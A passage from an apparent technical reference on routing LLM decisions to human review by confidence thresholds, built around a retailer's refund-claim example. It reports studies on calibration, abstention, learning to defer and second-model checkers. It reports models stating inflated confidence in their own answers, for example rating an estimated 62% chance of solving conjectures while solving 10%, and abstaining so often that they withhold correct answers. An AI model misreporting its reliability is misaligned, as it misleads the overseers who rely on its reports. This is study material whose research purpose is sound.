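Jung and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of setting a threshold for GPT-4. The first takes the score at face value, so a 90% target means a threshold of 0.9. The second picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the 500 labelled comparisons, with no safety margin. They tested the methods on summaries (TL;DR) with a 90% target and on chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) with an 85% target, repeating the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

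| How the threshold was set | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at face value | 90% | 42% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Tuned, no safety margin | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| Tuned, with safety margin (all three models) | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

Taking the score at face value almost never worked on Chatbot Arena, because the judges were overconfident. Tuning without a margin worked about half the time, as expected, since a threshold that just meets the target on one sample is about equally likely to meet or miss it on the next. Adding the margin seems to reduce coverage only slightly, though the comparison isn't exact because the last row also benefits from using three models.

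Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence barely separated good verdicts from bad ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets where they measured it. They instead showed the model several sets of example judgments, as if from different raters, and averaged the probabilities it gave with each set. This raised the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.76.

Simulating several raters also multiplies the number of calls. With five simulated raters, the full system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one, it cost about a third less, and coverage only fell from 63% to 61%. All three models are now old, but the method of setting thresholds would work the same way with newer ones.

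### What the guarantees assume

These methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv require the labelled and future cases to be independent draws from the same source. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If the retailer starts selling furniture, its 2,000 old claims about headphones no longer support the guarantee.

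How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the results still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Kotte made a bigger change, setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another whose overall error rate was above the target. The error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Gradual drift and selecting cases by score can also undermine a threshold.

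Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average error rate across all accepted cases, not within each group. The model could misread every receipt from one supplier, as in the receipt-date example, while the overall error rate stayed within the limit.

A separate guarantee for each group requires labelled cases from each group. To be 90% sure that the error rate for one supplier is below 5%, at a threshold fixed in advance, the retailer would need to check at least 45 accepted claims from that supplier and find no mistakes, since 0.95^45 is just under 0.1. This may be impractical for a retailer with hundreds of small suppliers.

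### When the fallback makes mistakes too

So far we have assumed that the employees make no mistakes. If they get 3% of claims wrong, a review costs $5 + 0.03 × $100 = $8 on average, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. If their accuracy varies between claims, no single threshold is right for all of them.

Research on learning to defer deals with this by including the fallback's mistakes in the cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. If the model is right with probability p and the employee with probability q, acting costs 100 × (1 − p) and escalating costs 5 + 100 × (1 − q). Escalating is cheaper when

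q − p > 0.05

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of two claims, so an automatic decision on either has an expected cost of $10. On the first, an employee would be right 97% of the time and a review has an expected cost of $8, so the program should escalate it. The second has a blurred receipt that employees also struggle to read. They would be right only 92% of the time, which raises the expected cost of a review to $13, so the program should decide that claim automatically. Chow's rule would escalate both claims if employees were assumed to be always right.

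The same reasoning applies when the fallback is a stronger model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best rule depends on how much more likely the second model is to be right than the first. The first model's confidence is good enough for deciding when to use the second model if the second is about equally accurate on every question, but not if both tend to fail on the same questions.

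A system with several fallbacks can compare them all. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each option's cost is its expected error plus a fee, and the best router picks the option with the lowest cost. Suppose an error on a claim costs the retailer $100. Its model has a 10% chance of being wrong, a stronger model costs 10 cents and has a 6% chance, and an employee costs $5 and has a 3% chance. The expected costs are $10, $6.10 and $8, so the stronger model should decide. Here the system chooses among options instead of applying a single threshold, which fits Li and colleagues' point that a threshold is only one special case of a policy that acts on confidence.

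The difficulty is estimating q for each claim. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) does this indirectly, using a sample of the expert's past decisions to train two functions together, one that makes predictions and one that chooses whether the model or the expert decides. Training them together can fit the model mainly to cases where the expert is weak.

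A retailer that already has a gate would struggle to collect such a sample, because its employees see only the claims that the gate escalates. The retailer would also have to send employees a random selection of high-scoring claims, at $5 each, and check their answers.

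## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

A gate that compares stated confidence with a threshold treats the number as an estimate of accuracy. Early research gave this some support. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with showing that models can state calibrated confidence if the prompt is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than the probabilities models gave their answers, while Xiong and colleagues (2023) got better results from agreement between repeated samples. More recent experiments suggest that stated confidence also reflects something other than the chance of being right.

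### Readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is better at predicting that its answer is right or that the model will stick with it. The two-stage design is adapted from animal experiments in which a rat smells a mixture of odours, picks left or right, and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

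1. The model answers a question. In a separate step, it rates its confidence in the answer, either with one of ten labels or with a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in the prompt mentions a later decision.
2. The model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit or abstain. If it commits, a fictitious user will see the answer. If it abstains, the user will see "I don't know".

Kumaran also recorded the probability that the model gave to the option it chose, and calibrated this probability on a separate set of questions. For each score, Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs on the same questions, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would commit. The decision–truth gap is the second AUROC minus the first, so a rating with an AUROC of 0.60 for correctness and 0.73 for commitment would have a gap of +0.13.

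Four models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) took the test without step-by-step reasoning, each on two sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of eight combinations of model and question set.

| Score | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Combinations with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
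| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The second row has only seven combinations because Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers to one set of questions at 100, which left too little variation to analyse. The gap for token probability did not reliably differ from zero.

Stated confidence predicted accuracy slightly better than chance, but it was much better at predicting what the model would do next. In the refund pipeline, a rating of 0.95 may mainly indicate that the model would stick with its decision to pay, which it might also do when it has misread the receipt.

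The result held for four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Kumaran tested them on four sets of questions, some at expert level, and found a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. Token probability was available in seven combinations and again showed no consistent gap, but it was no longer clearly the better guide to accuracy, since stated confidence was better in four of the seven. A reasoning model has usually settled on one option by the time it writes its final answer, so the probability of that last token reflects little of the doubt that arose along the way.

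### Could the gap be an artefact?

A model's stated confidence may predict whether it abstains better than it predicts whether its answer is right. That gap alone doesn't show that the confidence contains anything besides an estimate of accuracy. If the confidence is only a rough estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains whenever the confidence is below 0.7, it will predict abstention perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness.

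Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of each labelled rating that token probability could account for. If the rating were just a noisy estimate of accuracy, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran did the reverse and removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

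This test may be unable to distinguish a separate readiness to commit from an error that the rating and the decision share. If the model uses its rating to decide, any random error in the rating will carry over into the decision. The leftover part would then predict abstention even if the rating were meant only as an estimate of accuracy. The distinction hardly matters to the designer of a gate, because in both cases part of the score is unrelated to accuracy.

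Kumaran also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on Gemma 4's internal activity from just after the model had answered, before any prompt had mentioned committing or abstaining. The probe predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

The last experiment used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity and observing how its behaviour changes. Kumaran took the average difference in activity between answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with the equivalent pattern for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The pattern specific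 to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence is not the only influence on the decision. Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4 because the two patterns overlapped too much in Gemma 3.

A retailer might try to make its gate safer by asking the model a second question, such as whether to send the decision out or refer it to an employee. On this evidence, the answer would partly repeat the confidence rating, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

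### Does the model have better information than it states?

Small models seem to contain information about their accuracy that they don't state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question many times. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got each question right, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

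The researchers then compared two directions in the model's internal activity, one that tracked accuracy and one that tracked stated confidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04. In a related test, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

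Asking for the rating in a separate call may not solve this problem. Kumaran asked separately and still found that ratings tracked commitment more closely than accuracy. Miao and Ungar improved calibration by a factor of four to seven with a two-step method that estimates accuracy from the model's internal activity and then steers the stated number to match. Like MICE, this method needs access to the model's internals, which companies renting a model usually don't have.

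### Three ways of asking

If stated confidence measured one stable quantity, then different ways of asking for it should rank answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models, using 3,000 questions on facts and maths. They asked for confidence in three formats:

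- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns 0.

They compared the formats using rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Before running the experiment, they set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

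| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The numbers were the least informative of the three, since 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. Even among these, the model chose to pass 26.8% of the time when passing was an option. With a penalty of 2, the formula λ/(1 + λ) gives a threshold of 2/3, so a model with a 90% chance of being right should always answer. In about 3,500 cases, then, the model gave a rating that implied it should answer and then passed on the same question. (Whether models abstain sensibly under penalties is a separate problem.)

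The models all came from one family and were tiny by current standards, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models may be more consistent. Still, the result is a reason not to change a gate's confidence format casually. A retailer that replaced a 0–100 rating with "high", "medium" and "low" could escalate a very different set of claims.

### Reliability and resolution

Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still be a poor basis for a gate. They showed this by splitting the Brier score into three parts, a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 for assessing weather forecasts:

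Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the cases by confidence. For group k, let n_k be the number of cases, c_k their confidence and a_k the share that were right. Let n be the total number of cases and a the share of all cases that were right.

- Reliability = Σ (n_k/n) × (c_k − a_k)². This is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better.
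- Resolution = Σ (n_k/n) × (a_k − a)². This is how far accuracy in the groups differs from overall accuracy, so higher is better.
- Uncertainty = a × (1 − a). This depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for every score.

The model got seven of the ten refund claims in this reference's first table right, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The informative score assigned 1.00 to six claims, all of them right, and 0.25 to the other four, of which one was right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so reliability is 0. Resolution is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.7)² = 0.135.

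| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Inflated | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| Informative | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.210 | 0.075 |

The flat score is perfectly reliable but has no resolution. The inflated score has the highest possible resolution, because its two groups completely separate right answers from wrong ones, but its numbers are far from each group's actual accuracy. The retailer can use labelled cases to correct the inflated score but not the flat one, because adjusting the numbers improves reliability but not resolution.

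Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions where all three were available. The models got 28% of these questions right. One signal, sampling agreement, was how much ten answers to the same question agreed. Another, an internal probe, was trained to predict whether those answers would disagree.

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
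| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the calibration error of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution. Its error was low because it stayed close to the average, like a forecaster who predicts the usual chance of rain every day. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so software that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have accepted none in those nine.

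The stated confidence in this table comes from the five labels, which Ghosh and colleagues converted to probabilities and calibrated. The low error therefore doesn't apply to the raw 0–100 ratings, which were mostly 90 or higher. Sampling agreement cost about ten times as much to run.

### Few distinct ratings

A model that can state any number from 0 to 100 tends to use only a few of them. In a study from Amazon and Humboldt University, Qwen3-32B labelled film reviews as positive or negative and rated its confidence in each label (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*). It used only eight different ratings, and it gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar pattern.

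This limits a gate to a few thresholds. In the film-review test, escalating the least confident 23.6% of cases left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. A company that wanted 98% would have to use the next available threshold, which escalates 39.7% of cases and leaves an accuracy of 98.7%. It would escalate another 140 reviews out of about 870 because the first threshold fell a tenth of a percentage point short.

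Merdjanovska and colleagues offer a remedy for systems that can see token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it also gives probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Their method averages over these:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

Both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the first digit a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the second a probability of 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 8. The first digit contributes 72 + 16 = 88 and the second 4.5 + 0.8 = 5.3, so the score is 93.3 instead of 95. This method needs no extra calls to the model. On the film reviews, it raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and the company could reach 98% accuracy by escalating 28.1% of cases.

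### Stated confidence, token probability or sampling?

Studies disagree about which signal is best at separating right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUROCs from three sets of experiments.

| Models and task | Stated confidence | Token probability | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-reasoning models, multiple choice (Kumaran) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, sorting text into categories (Merdjanovska) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
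| Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, short answers (Kim and Kang) | 0.70 | 0.57 or 0.76 | – |

Sampling agreement came last in Merdjanovska and colleagues' comparison, although it had the best resolution in Ghosh and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the comparison used four samples instead of ten. Its task also had a short list of possible answers, so a model could easily give the same wrong one every time. When a model makes up a date or a name, its guesses can vary more.

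Token probability has two values in the last row because it depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. After the bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57, lower than that of stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability, it had an AUROC of 0.76, higher than that of stated confidence. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Which signal scores higher can therefore depend on the prompt used to measure token probability, and Kim and Kang found that some earlier papers don't report that prompt.

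The average token probability also rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for identical answers, so a threshold that escalated nearly every answer under the first prompt might pass most of them under the second. Kim and Kang advise setting the threshold with the same prompt that the system will use.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on the answer's form and on which model produced it. When Kim and Kang gave models an answer to rate, changing from one accepted form of a correct answer to another raised the average rating by 0.11. Correct answers were rated only 0.06 higher than plausible wrong ones on average, and in 46% of pairs both got the same rating. On questions a model had originally answered wrong, it rated its own wrong answer slightly higher than another model's. A company that has one model rate another's output should therefore not reuse a threshold that it set using the first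 model's ratings of its own answers.

Software can't easily use the wording of a model's reasoning in place of a stated confidence number. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a second model rate how assertive each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 82% of a set of legal questions right, and its reasoning scored 0.62 for assertiveness. On a set of very hard questions it got 11% right, but its assertiveness fell only to 0.55. Three methods of estimating the model's internal confidence on those hard questions gave averages of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 for the same text, so there was also no single internal value to compare the wording with.

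### Newer models

The case for token probability is weaker for recent models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared GPT models' scores for the quality of summaries with experts' ratings. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence was more reliable than token probability on subjective criteria such as relevance. But the two methods used different prompts. The best prompt for stated confidence warned the model that it had been overconfident and told it to argue both sides first, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking. Many companies can't use token probability anyway, because Claude has never returned token probabilities and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro.

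Newer models also vary widely in how well they rate themselves. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. A program that guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same generation, scored 0.367. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore make its gate much less useful.

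Two studies from autumn 2026 show what a gate at 0.9 would do with current or recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, including GPT-6 Luna and clef, on checking 9,852 texts for five kinds of error.

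| Model | Task | Share of answers at 0.9 or above | Share of the model's errors at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial questions | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial questions | 79% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Checking texts | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Checking texts | 65% | 47% |
| clef | Checking texts | 25% | 10% |

If a score were useless, the last two columns would be about equal, as they are for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or higher, averaging 98.5, but only 83% were right. The gate would have caught none of its 21 errors. Fable 5 rated 26 answers below 90, including 8 of its 13 errors. These figures come from the easier version of the test, in which the models saw only the relevant documents. They are also based on few questions, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong.

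GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate model on three of Liu and colleagues' five kinds of error, but a gate at 0.9 would let through more than two-thirds of its mistakes. A gate on clef would let through only a tenth, but it would escalate three-quarters of the texts. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so it might do better if allowed to reason in writing first.

Stated confidence can be much less accurate on hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself, on average, a 62% chance of resolving each open mathematical conjecture it had picked as promising, but resolved 10% of them.

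### What a gate's designer can infer from the number

Without labelled cases, a gate's designer can infer very little from a stated confidence of 0.95. The model would probably make the same decision if asked again, and answers at 0.95 are probably right somewhat more often than answers at 0.6. The designer can't conclude that 95% of the answers at 0.95 are right, or even that 80% are.

Suppose the retailer checks 2,000 old claims, of which the model got 12% wrong, and finds that the model rated 1,700 of them at exactly 0.95. Of these, 160 were wrong. The retailer then knows that a rating of 0.95 means the model is right about 91% of the time with this prompt and this mix of claims. That is below the 95% that its costs require, so it should not let the rating alone decide these claims. Raising the threshold won't help, because all 1,700 have the same rating.

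The retailer needs a second signal that varies within that group. This could be the probabilities the model assigned to the digits in "95", or how often repeated samples agree. A check that doesn't depend on the model's opinion, such as looking up whether the order number exists, may be better. The retailer can test any of these signals on the same 1,700 claims by seeing whether it ranks most of the 160 errors near the bottom. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the rating scale.

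## Should the model, a program or a second model make the decision?

The retailer could drop its gate, tell the model what mistakes cost and let it choose which claims to refer to an employee. It could keep the gate, so that the model supplies a score and a program decides. Or it could have a second model read each decision and the reasoning behind it before any money goes out. In most tests so far, programs have applied thresholds more reliably than models, but they can't correct a bad score. A second model can catch a problem that the score doesn't reflect, such as an order number the first model never found, but it costs more and makes mistakes of its own.

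### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Wang and colleagues used a test called RiskEval to compare models' own choices with a program's. The prompt gave the scoring rule described earlier, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to state its confidence. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 but never told the model the minimum confidence at which it should answer, λ/(1 + λ). The model had to work out that it needed at least 91% confidence to answer when the penalty was 10, and 99% when it was 100.

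As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, the ten models hardly changed their stated confidence or how often they abstained. For a gate, the confidence should stay the same, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty. The abstention rate should have risen steeply, but the models still answered nearly everything. Telling them to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

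Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the correct threshold to the same stated confidence. To compare results across penalties, they divided each score by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty. At a penalty of 10, a right answer scores 0.09, a wrong one −0.91 and an abstention 0. The average scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for penalties of 10 or more are given below.

| | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Program decides |
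|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Abstaining every time | – | 0 | 0 |

The program cut every model's losses, but abstaining every time would have been better. GPT-5-nano had the loss closest to zero, probably because the program accepted very few of its answers. Its average confidence was 0.51, and the threshold was never below 0.91. Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.50, so many of its wrong answers cleared the threshold.

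The program did better when the questions were easier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to 0.007 at the same high penalties, and GPT-5-mini's from −0.181 to 0.007. School maths problems left little room for improvement. The program made GPT-5-nano's score slightly worse there, because the model's confidence averaged 0.81 although nearly all its answers were right.

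### Evidence that models do act on their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

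GPT-4o's first-round confidence predicted whether it would abstain in the second round much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The prompt mentioned no threshold, but the model was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. It wasn't very good at choosing when to abstain, though. Its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell from 637 to 300. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

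The researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by steering Gemma 3's internal activity along a pattern that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered furthest toward low confidence and 7% of the time when steered furthest toward high confidence. This is strong evidence that something in the pattern drives the decision, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the contrasting examples by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may partly encode a tendency to abstain.

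In the last experiment, the prompt stated a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and told the model to silently rate its confidence and compare it with the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained far too often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tested 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made the model abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

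Mentioning a threshold also shifted GPT-4o's token probabilities to reflect the instruction. If a program then compared those probabilities with the same threshold, it would count the threshold twice. A company that wants a program to decide should therefore keep the threshold out of the model's prompt.

### Paying for "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed how often models abstain by rewarding abstention as well as penalising errors. Its prompt scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also requires the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A model that abstains must then give its best guess, which shows whether abstaining avoided an error.

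On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions under a plain prompt and got 53% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Each part of the I-CALM prompt mattered. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many answers that would have been right.

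Zong and colleagues also multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time. The ideal threshold in this table follows from the payoffs. In the first row, answering is worth p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ideal threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 6% |
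| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

A penalty of 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was almost certain, but it behaved much as it had with a penalty of 1. This matches the results in RiskEval. Rewarding the model for abstaining had a large effect, but not large enough. A model that gets 40 points for "I don't know" and at most 1 for an answer should never answer, yet the reported rates imply GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions.

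A program that ranked answers by stated confidence did about as well as I-CALM when both answered the same share of questions. With GPT-5 mini, 32% of the program's answers were wrong, compared with 36% of I-CALM's. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 33% and 32%. I-CALM did clearly better only with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, where 52% of its answers were wrong, compared with 57% of the program's. The paper's main reported gain, 28.7% in how well abstentions target errors, is the average of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

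### How these findings fit together

Kumaran and colleagues mainly measured which questions a model abstains on, while Wang and colleagues measured whether it abstains more often when mistakes have worse consequences. A model can be good at choosing which questions to abstain on but bad at adjusting for the consequences, like an employee who refers the most confusing claims to a manager but ignores whether they are for $40 or $1,000.

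The prompts also left different amounts of work to the model. In RiskEval, the model had to turn a penalty into a threshold, while in the causal study it only had to compare its confidence with a given threshold. I-CALM offered a reward for abstaining, which may work partly as a hint that abstaining is welcome.

Moon's experiments on 12 versions of small open models show how strong such hints can be. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. **A model that abstains often isn't necessarily following the threshold.** To find out, a company has to change the threshold and see whether the decisions change.

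Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. A program never gets this comparison wrong. Larger models can presumably do it too. Moon cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that frontier models chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

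Some evidence suggests that newer models respond more to stated costs. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in test instructions, and Moon reports that they found four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. RiskEval, the causal study and I-CALM did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, which may be better at weighing stated costs.

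Even when a model weighs costs sensibly, its operator can't see the cut-off it uses, and another model may use a different one. In the study of commitment, Kumaran gave four models the same prompt and the same kind of factual questions. Qwen 3 abstained on 9% of the questions, Gemma 4 on 15%, Gemma 3 on 68% and GPT-4o on 72%, although their accuracy differed by only 11 points. If the retailer let the model decide, switching models could send eight times as many claims to its employees.

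A program's threshold is visible and easy to change, but it needs suitable labelled cases. When Moon calibrated a score on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set, the program did worse than the models did with the "I abstain" line. A separately trained selector can instead choose which of a fixed model's answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, such a selector gave more answers with fewer errors than a calibrated filter on one question set, but the paper doesn't claim that it abstains reliably across datasets.

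This favours a program whose threshold the retailer sets using its own past claims. The model can still have the option to abstain, since an abstention may reflect a problem that its score doesn't. The program should escalate a claim when the model abstains, but it shouldn't pay one just because the model answers.

### Having a second model read the reasoning

A check that sees only the final answer can be almost useless. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a model rated its own answers to maths problems from 0 to 100 without seeing its working. Each rating added about 8 tokens to the roughly 235 used to solve the problem, but the ratings' rank correlation with correctness was 0.02.

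The model's working gives a checker much more information. In the refund pipeline, it might contain the words "order number not found", or show that the model read 03/11/2026 as 11 March. The second model has to check the substance of the reasoning because the tone is a poor indicator of accuracy, as Gani and colleagues found.

How well this works depends heavily on the checker. *VERDI* (2026) calculates a confidence from the steps that a judging model writes down as it verifies an answer, without calling the model again. This confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.91 with GPT models as judges, but only 0.56 to 0.70 with Qwen models. Training can improve a checker. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a model trained to judge solutions and explain its verdicts separated right from wrong answers to competition maths problems much more clearly than the original model.

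Having a second model read a long chain of reasoning is expensive, and the same money might buy a second attempt at the question. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested this alternative on three mid-sized models. Averaging stated confidence with the agreement between two attempts raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 in maths, and by about 0.06 in other subjects. A company should pay for a second model to read the reasoning only if it can improve on those results.

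Reviewing a second model's false alarms may cost more than running the model. Suppose 800 claims a day pass the retailer's gate and 40 of those decisions are wrong. A second model checks all 800 at 2 cents each, which costs $16. It flags 20 of the wrong decisions and 38 of the 760 right ones, so employees review 58 claims for $290. If they make no mistakes, this prevents $2,000 in errors. A model that flagged half of all claims at random would also catch about 20 errors, but the reviews would cost $2,000, as much as the errors they prevented.

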